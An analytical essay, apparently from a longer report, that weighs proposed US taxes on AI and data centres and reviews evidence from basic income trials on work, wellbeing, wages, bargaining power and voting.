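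The starting rates are too low to save many jobs. In the earlier example of a worker who cost $53,700 a year and a machine that cost $42,300, a 3% tax would raise the machine's cost by about $1,300. It would take a tax of about 27% to make the machine as expensive as the worker. The starting rates are also too low to replace taxes on work. US payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, so a 3% tax would match them only if taxable AI revenue were twice GDP.

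The tax would raise more money when unemployment was higher, but unemployment is a poor measure of what AI does to workers. A recession would raise the tax even if AI did not cause it. The bill uses U-4, an unemployment rate that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. AI could also lead people to retire early or take a pay cut, and U-4 would not count them. The labour share of income reached a record low in 2026 while unemployment was low, so the tax could stay at its lowest rate while workers lost a lot of income.

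The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. PRIA reports that the jobs must be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, and that a human must do the main duties. The jobs must also come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar prefers funding jobs to giving people cash because he thinks Americans want to work, and he calls a small universal basic income "dystopic".

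The House sent the bill to its committees on education and workforce and on taxation, according to the U.S. Congress (2026) record.

### Can officials count tokens?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a think tank, asks in Bloomberg Government how anyone would identify a single token. Casar replies in an op-ed that AI companies already count tokens because they charge large customers for them. A company does know how many tokens it has processed, but it also decides how its model divides text into tokens. If a new version used longer tokens, the same document might contain half as many, and a fixed tax per token would then raise half as much from the same work.

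Falling prices cause a bigger problem for a tax set at a fixed amount per token. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the fall at roughly 200-fold a year for two years. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is $1. If the price drops to 5 cents and the tax stays at $1, the tax is twenty times the price. A percentage tax like Casar's avoids this because it falls with the price. A 10% tax, for example, would drop from $1 to half a cent. But its revenue depends on how much people spend on AI. If prices fall 200-fold, people have to use 200 times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.

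The newsletter also warns that American firms would switch to foreign providers. A tax on sales to American customers, wherever the seller is, would remove much of the incentive to switch, as VAT does for imported digital services. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* favours a tax at the point of sale and argues that governments could enforce it using existing arrangements for overseeing computing power.

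Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys such a model if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Cost-cutting is easy to establish when a company fires fifty clerks and installs a model the next day, but much harder when a growing company never hires the fifty clerks. The shortfall in white-collar jobs so far has come from firms not hiring.

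Small users would bear some of the tax even if only large AI companies paid it. At a rate of 3%, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay at most 60 cents more a month, while a start-up that spends half its revenue on tokens and keeps 5% as profit could lose nearly a third of that profit.

### Taxing data centres

Officials can measure electricity more easily than tokens. In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use and wrote that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. She did not give a rate for the energy tax. She also called for a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax.

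A bill introduced by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for public lands, housing and infrastructure, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia already charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its tax took effect in July 2026 and covers power that data centres generate as well as power they buy, according to Techstrong IT.

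At typical industrial prices, an electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour adds about a tenth to a data centre's power bill. But the tax bears little relation to what AI earns. If new chips produce twice as many tokens from the same electricity, the tax on each token halves. A data centre that stores bank records pays the same rate as one that runs an AI model. An electricity tax is a sensible way to charge data centres for the strain they put on the grid, but a poor replacement for taxes on wages.

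Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, would instead tax data centre operators' total receipts. His August proposal exempts small operators and most data centres built before 2024. It would cover data centres in space, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space*. Wyden suggested a rate in the "low single digits". Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, object that this could be far heavier than it sounds. Like a digital services tax, the tax ignores costs, so a 4% rate would take twice the profit of an operator whose profit is 2% of its receipts.

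Wyden and another senator, Mark Warner, would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of data centre equipment in the first year. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, mostly in the early years, because companies would still deduct the full cost eventually. They estimate that it would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036.

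Many states and cities do the opposite and give data centres tax breaks. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions among the policies that have helped to fund the AI boom. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes blocking data centres but would start by ending all such subsidies, because he expects companies to build the centres anyway. If he is right, governments could raise money without creating a new tax.

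Chicago taxes the customers instead. Its tax on leased property also covers cloud computing, so people and businesses pay it when they use software on someone else's computers. The tax is close to a tax on AI services, but it too falls partly on businesses' inputs.

### Profits, advertising and layoffs

A tax on excess profits would apply only to a company's rent, which is its profit minus a normal return on its investments. The company could lower its bill by overstating what it had invested or by using transfer prices to move profits abroad.

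A tax on profits would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Ramzanali notes that these companies are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, while Nvidia, Microsoft and others profit from supplying them. Korinek and Lockwood consider it efficient to tax a chipmaker's monopoly profits, but not the ordinary return a data centre earns on the chips it buys.

Senator Mark Kelly has proposed several of these tax bases at different times. In his earlier plan for an "AI Horizon Fund", he suggested taxing large users of power, water and land, profits from AI advertising tools, or windfalls in AI revenue (Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Releases AI for America*). The bill he introduced in September 2026, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies. The money would fund programmes for workers and higher unemployment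 benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Because advertising already brings in money, the tax could raise revenue before AI itself becomes profitable.

Governments could also charge employers for each worker they replace with AI. US states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers claim more benefits. A tax on AI layoffs would require officials to decide why each person lost their job, and employers would give other reasons to avoid the tax. Taxing every layoff would avoid this problem, but it would make employers more cautious about hiring.

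None of these federal bills has become law. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Republicans are divided on taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the idea "not bad".

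### Would ordinary taxes on capital work better?

Elena Patel, who co-wrote Brookings' October 2026 review *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, and her colleague Tracy Gordon had warned in August that a tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". Leddy reports that they expect it to slow the adoption of AI without raising enough to deal with the national debt, and that they would reform taxes on capital in general. Casar responds that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow as AI replaced workers.

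An example supports Patel and Gordon. Suppose a bank replaces staff who cost it $50 million a year with AI services that cost $10 million. Labour is taxed at an effective rate of 25.5%, so the government loses about $12.8 million if the staff don't find other jobs. A 3% tax on the AI company's revenue recovers $0.3 million, while the 21% corporate tax on the bank's extra $40 million of profit recovers $8.4 million. Most of the gain goes to the company that uses AI, so a tax on AI companies captures little of it.

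Lautz and colleagues are too optimistic when they go further and argue that existing taxes will probably capture any exceptional returns from AI. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Some of the tax is only delayed, because these companies are deducting huge investments at once, but the delay will continue for as long as their investments keep growing. Governments can also combine a data centre tax with a higher corporate tax rate. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper on Wyden's plan presents the data centre tax as an addition to a higher corporate rate.

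If a narrow AI tax paid for millions of jobs, an AI company could put those jobs at risk by threatening to leave, which is the danger Carvalho describes. A tax on revenue could also make AI companies larger by encouraging them to buy their business customers. Suppose a model developer sells access for $100 to a firm that builds a medical assistant and sells it for $150. A 3% tax on each sale comes to $7.50 in total. If the developer buys the firm and sells the assistant itself, the tax falls to $4.50.

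## What have basic income trials found?

Paying everyone a basic income is the simplest way to pass tax revenue on to households. Researchers have tested versions of this idea since 1968, usually by paying randomly chosen people and comparing them with similar people who got little or nothing. In recent American trials, payments that go only to a particular group, such as people on low incomes, are often called "guaranteed income".

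| Programme | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax, 1968–1982 | Mostly working families on low incomes | A minimum income that shrank as earnings rose | Mostly 3 to 5 years | Similar families |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 other unemployed people |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 adults who got $50 a month |
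| Germany, 2021–2024 | 122 working people | €1,200 a month | 3 years | About 1,580 people who got nothing |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $23 a month | 12 years | 100 villages without payments |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly every resident | $1,606 in 2019 | No end date | Similar US states |

Alaska's dividend is a permanent policy rather than a trial. The state pays it from a fund built on oil revenue.

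### How much less do people work?

Cash transfers can reduce work in two ways. They make people richer, and some respond by working less, which economists call the income effect. If the payment shrinks as people earn more, they also gain less from each hour of work, which can lead them to work less. This is the substitution effect. A family that loses 50 cents of its payment for each dollar it earns gains only $10 from an hour that pays $20.

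The American negative income tax experiments combined both effects. In a 1985 comparison, the economist Philip Robins found that husbands cut their hours by an average of about 5%, wives by about 21% and single mothers by about 13%. The gap between husbands and wives was smaller in absolute terms, at roughly 90 hours a year for husbands and 120 for wives, because the wives had worked far fewer hours to begin with.

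*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund. Recipients kept the full payment whatever they earned, so the trial isolates the income effect. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had an average income of about $29,900. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, which got only $50 a month. They worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Households earned about 28 cents less for every extra dollar they received, so an additional $11,400 a year left them about $8,200 better off.

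The measured fall in employment depended heavily on the data source. It was 2.3 percentage points in surveys alone and 6.6 in employers' reports to the state. Those reports leave out gig and contract work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. Trials that rely only on surveys may therefore miss part of the effect.

Unlike OpenResearch's trial, Finland's left people without jobs no richer, because the basic income roughly matched the unemployment benefit it replaced. But recipients kept it if they found work. Someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month gained about €1,150 after taxes and lost benefits, compared with about €690 without the basic income.

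This large improvement in incentives had little effect. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that in the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but the government had meanwhile tightened the benefit rules, mainly for the control group, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. Many of the recipients had been unemployed for a long time, and a third had only a basic education. Verho and colleagues suggest that they were out of work because they lacked skills, a problem that better incentives could not fix.

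*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that German recipients did not leave work. A few seem to have moved to part-time jobs, though this shift was not statistically significant. But the main comparison covered only 107 recipients, according to Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. If employment had fallen by 4.1 percentage points, as it did in the American trial, only about four of them would have stopped working. The German result is therefore good evidence against a mass exit from work, but it can't rule out a decline as large as the American one.

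The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the first dividend. They found no effect on total employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the dividend made some people work less, but that residents spent it at local businesses, which then hired more. The dividend is also small, about $134 a month in 2019.

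### Forty pilots and two conclusions

Dozens of American cities ran their own trials after 2017. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 of them and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it reviewed. That figure can mislead on its own, because some of the evidence comes from participants' own accounts and from studies without random selection. Many of the pilots also started during the pandemic, when a lot of people would have gone back to work anyway.

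In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) look only at the 30 randomised trials with employment results. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points. Individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, as one would expect from small samples. Half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer, and researchers typically lost touch with more than a third of the participants.

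In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. These larger trials deserve more weight, though one of them, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its participants. Paying $500 to $1,000 a month probably causes a modest fall in work among Americans on low incomes. Smaller payments seem to have less effect. Baby's First Years, a trial that paid low-income new mothers $333 a month for over six years, had no detectable effect on whether they worked.

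### Spending, health and wellbeing

American recipients used most of their extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare or looking for a job. Recipients didn't find better jobs, and the payments had no significant effect on their education. They spent nearly all the money as it came in, mainly on everyday goods and services. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that German recipients gave almost 8% of their payments to charities, relatives and friends.

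Bohmann and colleagues also found better mental health and greater life satisfaction. In the OpenResearch trial, wellbeing improved in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level, although the payments continued. Corinth and Mayhew add that the trial had few significant effects on health.

In a telephone survey on Finland's trial, recipients reported less depression and loneliness and more confidence in their future than the control group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). People who were doing well may have been more willing to talk.

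Official records avoid this problem because they cover everyone in the trial. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, found that the payments reduced the share of people buying psychiatric medication by 1.6 percentage points, from about 20%. The share who saw a doctor or nurse about their mental health fell by 1.5 points. These improvements seem real, but neither was statistically significant after the payments stopped.

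Trial results differ between countries partly because some payments replace existing benefits and others add to them. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, which brings together the existing studies, finds little evidence that a basic income does better than existing social assistance. It reports that payments on top of existing benefits may reduce mental distress, and that payments larger than those benefits may improve life satisfaction. Finland mostly changed the conditions attached to a benefit, whereas Illinois passed a law so that OpenResearch's recipients could keep their other benefits.

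From 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 randomly chosen artists a basic income of €325 a week, and they spent several more hours a week on their art than the control group. An official cost-benefit study estimated that each euro of public money produced €1.39 in benefits. Most of this was the cash value that analysts put on the artists' improved wellbeing, so a different valuation could turn the gain into a loss. Scotland has since announced a £30 million trial for up to 2,000 artists, according to Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*.

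### Why Kenyans did not work less

In poor countries, cash can pay for a sewing machine or a shop's first stock as well as for food and free time. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2026) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. They found that recipients on average worked more, earned more and ate better, and that more of their children enrolled in school.

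The largest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sends money to people's phones. Adults in 44 villages get $0.75 a day for 12 years, adults in 80 villages got the same daily amount for two years, and adults in another 71 got about $500 each in a single payment. For *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed all three groups after about two years, when people in each had received roughly the same total.

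The 12-year villages had 25% more non-farm businesses than villages without payments, and the businesses' revenue minus costs nearly doubled. People worked fewer hours on other people's farms and more for themselves, so their total hours did not change. Depression fell and people ate more protein.

The two-year payments produced smaller gains than the 12-year promise, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues argue that people who expected another decade of income had more reason to save for an investment, and far more of them joined savings clubs. The one-off payments did at least as much for businesses as the 12-year promise, which costs almost $3,300 per person, but they did less to reduce depression. A government might therefore prefer a single large payment if it wants people to start businesses, and continuing payments if it wants them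 to feel secure.

### Where the money goes next

The best evidence on what happens to people who receive nothing also comes from Kenya. In a separate study, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The transfers were worth over 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, a figure economists call the local multiplier.

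The transfers raised local incomes through repeated spending. Egger and colleagues estimate that people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services produced locally. The shopkeepers and farmers who earned those 76 cents then spent 76% of that, or 58 cents, locally. After five rounds, each dollar transferred had added about $2.36 to local incomes. Neighbouring households that received no transfer were spending 13% more a year and a half after the payments began.

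Average prices rose by only 0.1%, so inflation took away little of the gain. Prices would have risen more if people had more money to spend on the same amount of goods, but Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had a lot of spare capacity. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, so its owner could serve several more without hiring anyone or charging more.

Land prices are different because nobody can produce more land. In the villages that Banerjee and colleagues studied, households' valuations of their land rose by more than the money they had received. Buildings and other improvements explain some of the increase, but people may also have thought the payments made their villages better places to live.

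GiveDirectly is paying as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each, roughly the country's annual output per person, according to *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026).

### What no trial has tested

A full basic income would go to everyone for life, and people in the same economy would pay for it through taxes. No trial has combined these features, and none has taken place in an economy with few jobs.

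Some programmes come close in one or two respects. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but it is small and comes from oil. Prochazka (2026), in *How basic income became impossible to ignore*, points out that a sovereign state, the Marshall Islands, now pays a recurring income. It began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in late 2025, but the money comes from a trust fund that the United States largely financed. Mexico has made its public pension universal for older people. *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026) finds that the poorest recipients worked less, while richer ones worked as much as before.

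A guaranteed lifetime income could reduce work more than a trial does. OpenResearch paid each recipient $36,000 over three years, while a 30-year-old who received $12,000 a year until the age of 80 would get $600,000. The recipients also knew they would need a job when the payments ended, and they looked harder for one in the last year. But they spent the money as they received it rather than spreading it over their lives, so their response may be closer to what a permanent income would produce than the difference in totals suggests.

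Taxes would matter at least as much. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium (2026)* notes that existing experiments are not truly universal and cannot be used to answer questions about the whole economy. In a trial, outsiders provide the money and every recipient gets richer, so the results don't show how people would respond to the taxes that fund a national scheme. Under a national scheme, someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no richer, but keeps less of each extra dollar earned.

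The Kenyan multiplier depends on outside money too. If a $1 transfer comes from a local taxpayer who would have spent 50 cents of it nearby, the first round of spending adds 26 cents instead of 76.

### Which results would survive automation?

People on a basic income would probably still work a little less when machines did most of the work, but this would matter much less than it does now. American households in the OpenResearch trial earned about $3,200 less a year, so the economy lost roughly that much work from each. If machines could do the same work for a tenth of the price, replacing it would cost about $320. When there are more applicants than jobs, someone who quits also makes room for a person who wants the job more. The usual objection to a basic income, that people will stop working, therefore gets weaker as automation advances, though it still matters during the transition,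 while hospitals and building sites are short of workers.

Finland's result would probably hold under broad automation too. If better incentives did not get unemployed Finns into work when there were jobs, they are unlikely to do so when there are hardly any. The American trial gives little reason to hope that people would use a basic income to retrain.

The trials' results on wellbeing are a poor guide to wellbeing under broad automation, because the trials mostly added money to what people already had, whereas automation would first take away their wages. A household that earned $29,900 and got another $12,000 from OpenResearch had 40% more income. If the same household lost all its earnings and received $12,000, it would have 60% less, and its members would also lose whatever they valued about having a job. The unemployed Finns are the recipients most like people in that position. They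 felt somewhat better, but they had generous public services, and the payment did not replace a salary they had just lost.

The business boom in Kenya is the finding least likely to carry over to an automated economy. It happened because people with little equipment could buy some and sell to neighbours who had more to spend. With broad automation, most of that spending would go to the owners of the machines, and new shopkeepers would have to compete with them. The effect on prices might carry over in part. Robot factories could meet extra demand for furniture as easily as Kenyan shopkeepers met it for food, but they couldn't make more land in popular places. Landlords could then take some of the basic income by raising rents, which strengthens the case for taxing land.

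### What would a national scheme cost?

The gross cost of a basic income, as a share of GDP, is the payment divided by GDP per person. In 2025, the United States had about 340 million people and a GDP of about $31 trillion, or roughly $91,000 per person. Paying everyone $12,000 a year, the amount OpenResearch gave participants in its trial, would cost about $4.1 trillion, or 13% of GDP. A $12,000 payment is below the official poverty line for a single person, about $16,000.

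The scheme would cost about half as much as US governments now collect in tax. Letting the payment replace part of existing benefits would reduce the cost. If the government cut benefits by $12,000 for each of the roughly 70 million people who receive Social Security, the cost would fall to about 10.5% of GDP, but these people would gain nothing.

Santens reports that President Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress. With about 270 million adults, even that single payment would cost around $1.35 trillion, or more than 4% of GDP.

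The net cost is lower, because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. Suppose a flat tax on all income covers the whole 13% of GDP. The table divides households into five equal groups, with income shares close to those in the United States today, and assumes that all households are the same size.

| Households | Share of income | Tax (% of GDP) | Payments (% of GDP) | Net gain (% of GDP) |
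|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 3% | 0.4 | 2.6 | +2.2 |
| Second fifth | 8% | 1.0 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Middle fifth | 14% | 1.8 | 2.6 | +0.8 |
| Fourth fifth | 23% | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Richest fifth | 52% | 6.8 | 2.6 | −4.2 |

The scheme moves 4.6% of GDP from the top two groups to the other three, and the remaining 8.4% goes back to the people who paid it. Supporters of a basic income usually prefer the net figure, 4.6%, and opponents the gross figure, 13%. The net figure measures how much richer or poorer people become, but the gross figure determines the tax rate and therefore how much the tax discourages work and saving. A tax on income worth 80% of GDP would need a rate of about 16%, on top of existing taxes.

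People who worked less would also pay less tax. Bernhard and colleagues estimate the lost tax at about 7.5% of the payments in Germany. The same proportional loss in the United States would raise the gross cost from 13% of GDP to about 14%.

Automation would bring the net cost closer to the gross cost. If income became as concentrated as American wealth is now, about 75% would go to the richest tenth and 2% to the poorer half. The same $12,000 payment would still cost 13% of GDP before tax, but the net transfer would rise from 4.6% to about 8.5%, all of it paid by the richest tenth.

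## Does an unconditional income strengthen people's bargaining position?

Many supporters want a basic income for the power it would give people as well as for the money. Someone with no savings has to take whatever job is available, on the employer's terms. Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, defines freedom as "the power to say no". He argues that people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are in effect forced labourers, and that a basic income would free them.

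*Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option* (Howard and Mathur, 2025) traces related arguments by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Van Parijs expects a basic income to increase bargaining power "by multiplying exit options". A worker who can afford to quit can also stay and ask for better conditions, and the employer has a reason to listen because the worker could leave. Wright adds that the payment could work as a strike fund. A worker who has $6,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month can strike for two months, or for three with a basic income of $1,000 a month.

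### What a payment does to a wage

Economists have a simple formula for this kind of bargain. Suppose a worker adds p to an employer's income and would have an income of b without the job. If the worker gets a share φ of the gain from making a deal, the wage is:

w = b + φ(p − b)

With p at 100 and b at 20, the deal is worth 80. If the two sides split this equally, φ is 0.5 and the wage is 60. Raising b to 40 lifts the wage to 70.

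But this formula applies to unemployment benefits, which people lose when they start work. People keep a basic income whether or not they take the job, so it doesn't make refusing more attractive relative to accepting. Bernhard and colleagues use a job-search model to show that such a payment leaves wages unchanged unless having more money changes what people want from a job.

An unconditional income may well strengthen people's bargaining position. A person with nothing might clean offices at night for very little, but might want much more pay if they already had some income. If people take a job only when it raises their income by at least half, the lowest wage they accept is 10 with a basic income of 20, and 20 with a basic income of 40. The table shows the wage if the two sides settle halfway between the lowest wage the worker would accept and the highest the employer would pay.

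| Income without the job | Wage if the worker adds 100 | Wage if the worker adds 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 20, lost on taking the job | 60 | 25 |
| Benefit of 40, lost on taking the job | 70 | No deal |
| Basic income of 20, kept | 55 | 20 |
| Basic income of 40, kept | 60 | 25 |

The last column shows what AI could do. If a machine can do the job for 30, no employer will pay a person more than that. Someone with a benefit of 40 would lose money by working, so the two sides can't agree on any wage. Someone with a basic income of 40 could still get a wage of 25, but the employer would gain only 5 by hiring them and so would lose little by refusing. Once the machine costs less than 20, these two can't agree on a wage either. The person still has the 40 to live on, but has no leverage over the employer.

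A basic income could reduce some wages. People who need the money less might accept lower pay for work they enjoy, or use their stronger position to ask for shorter hours instead of a raise. In theory, then, wages could rise or fall.

### Do employers pay more?

Austria provides the most direct test of the formula, because its government changed unemployment benefits in four large reforms. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues calculated that the standard bargaining model predicts a wage increase of 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. They found an increase of less than one cent and could rule out anything above three cents. Wages barely responded even among low-paid workers and people who had recently been unemployed. Most employees would much rather keep their job than live on benefits, so a slightly higher benefit may not make a threat to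 quit more believable.

The basic income trials also found no increase in pay. In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues asked people for the lowest monthly wage at which they would accept a new job. Recipients' answers averaged about €2,420 and the control group's about €2,500. The difference was not statistically significant, and if a basic income strengthened people's bargaining position, recipients would be expected to ask for more than the control group. Recipients also sent fewer job applications.

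In the American trial, recipients' hourly wages were 11 cents lower than the control group's, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 60 cents. The payments did let people stay out of work longer, with the average spell without a job lasting 0.8 months more than the control group's 7.8 months. But recipients applied for much the same jobs as everyone else, which suggests that they weren't holding out for something better. They were more likely to say that they would only take work that was interesting or had flexible hours, but the survey had so many questions that this could easily be due to chance.

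These trials can't show what would happen if everyone could refuse a bad job. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million. If one of them turned down a job, the employer could hire the next applicant.

Mincome, an experiment in the Canadian province of Manitoba in the 1970s, comes closer. Everyone in the town of Dauphin was eligible for a guaranteed income, and according to *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017), no rich country has tested one on a whole town before or since. *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income* (Calnitsky, 2020) considers whether employers would treat the payments as a subsidy and keep wages low, or have to raise wages because people had an alternative to work. Its evidence from local firms supports the second prediction. That evidence comes from one small town, but Mincome is the only one of these tests in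 which employers faced a whole workforce with a guaranteed income. Mincome's payments shrank as people earned more, so they worked partly like the benefit in the formula.

Howard and Mathur studied two pilots in South Asia that combined cash with help from community organisers. In Hyderabad, India, about 350 households received payments for 18 months, worth roughly a quarter of their income. Many recipients collected garbage for a living. At the end, 95% were still doing the same kind of work, but they did less of it. The share of households working seven days a week fell from 55% to 39% by the halfway point, then rose to 46% by the end. There was no control group, so other changes in the city could explain part of this.

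The garbage collectors also formed an organisation that demanded insurance, official recognition and a fixed fee from each household. Howard and Mathur think the community organisers were essential to this, and that the cash helped mainly because it made people trust the organisers. Nobody used the cash as a strike fund, but the case suggests that people with a little security find it easier to organise, which could matter more than any one worker's threat to quit.

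### Why the power to say no might be weak

The size of the payment is an obvious problem. Wright thought it had to support a "respectable, no-frills" life before people could really leave their jobs. The University of Bath's *The power to walk away* points out that the most feasible European proposals would pay too little for most workers to quit without another job lined up. The payment would also have to last, because few people would give up a career for an income that might stop in three years.

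Even a generous, permanent payment would help some workers much more than others. Howard and Mathur describe an argument by Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere that a threat to leave works only if the employer would struggle to replace the worker. A hospital might offer a surgeon more money to stay, then save money by cutting its cleaners' pay, because dozens of people are waiting to take the cleaners' jobs.

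Automation would put far more people in the cleaners' position. If workers did use a basic income to win higher wages, employers would have another reason to buy machines. A strike fund has the same weakness. It lets workers stay out longer, but a longer strike doesn't put pressure on an employer who can use robots instead.

The power to refuse a job is likely to be most useful during the transition to broad automation, while employers still need many workers and those workers could use it to bargain for better terms. After that, a basic income would mainly free people from bad jobs, which is valuable in itself.

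### Do recipients vote more?

People who lose their leverage over employers might still have some over politicians. In *Basic Income as Power to the People*, Widerquist argues that security from want would give ordinary people enormous power, and that elites oppose a basic income largely because they fear that power. Poor people vote less than rich people in most Western democracies, so giving them money might lead more of them to vote.

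In the United States, an unconditional income did not strengthen recipients' bargaining position. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* studies the same 1,000 people as Vivalt and colleagues' paper, who each received $1,000 a month. The money did not change their political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. The study rules out an effect on participation as large as the usual difference in turnout between people whose incomes differ by that much.

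Finland's experiment had a different result. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) used official voting records, which are more reliable than asking people whether they voted. In the municipal elections of April 2017, about three months after the payments began, turnout was 36% in the control group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients. This average effect was borderline statistically significant, partly because digital records covered 655 of the 2,000 recipients.

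The increase came from people who vote in only some elections. Their turnout rose by 6.5 points in 2017 and by 4.9 points in the national election of April 2019, after the payments had stopped. By 2021 the estimated increase was 3.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Extra money does not seem to explain why turnout rose in the Finnish trial. Turnout rose by about 5 percentage points among recipients who stayed unemployed for most of the year, although they received roughly the same amount as the control group. It did not rise among recipients who found work, who were the ones who gained financially. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that turnout rose because the government paid people without supervising them. In the trial's telephone survey, which few people answered, recipients also reported more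 trust in parliament than the control group did. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about the 57th percentile.

The source of the money may help explain why the two trials differ. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that government payments may change people's politics because people credit the government for them, whereas the American money came from a nonprofit. The Finnish recipients also knew they were part of a special experiment, while the control group did not. If everyone received the payment, it might not feel like a sign of respect for long.

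Permanent payments have also had mixed effects on voting. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research which found that Alaska's dividend and Brazil's monthly payments to poor people raise turnout. In North Carolina, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians shares its casino profits among its members. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, by Randall Akee and colleagues, followed two generations of the same families. The money did not change how often parents voted, but children from poorer families became more likely to vote as adults. A basic income might therefore take twenty years to have its full political effect.

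### Dependants or a constituency?

A population that lives on government payments could be seen either as dependants whom a government could threaten or as a powerful constituency with a shared interest in protecting its income, as pensioners are today.

Holmes takes the first view. He argues that people living on stipends might have plenty to consume but would have nothing to withhold, so their rights would become favours that the people in power could take back. The danger grows as other income disappears. If the government stopped paying a basic income of $12,000, someone who also earns $40,000 would lose 23% of their income, while someone with no other income would lose all of it.

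A government can threaten people one at a time much more easily than all at once. If an official can stop one protester's payment, the other recipients lose nothing and may stay quiet. If the law requires equal payments for everyone, the government can't cut the protester's payment without cutting everyone else's, which would turn many voters against it.

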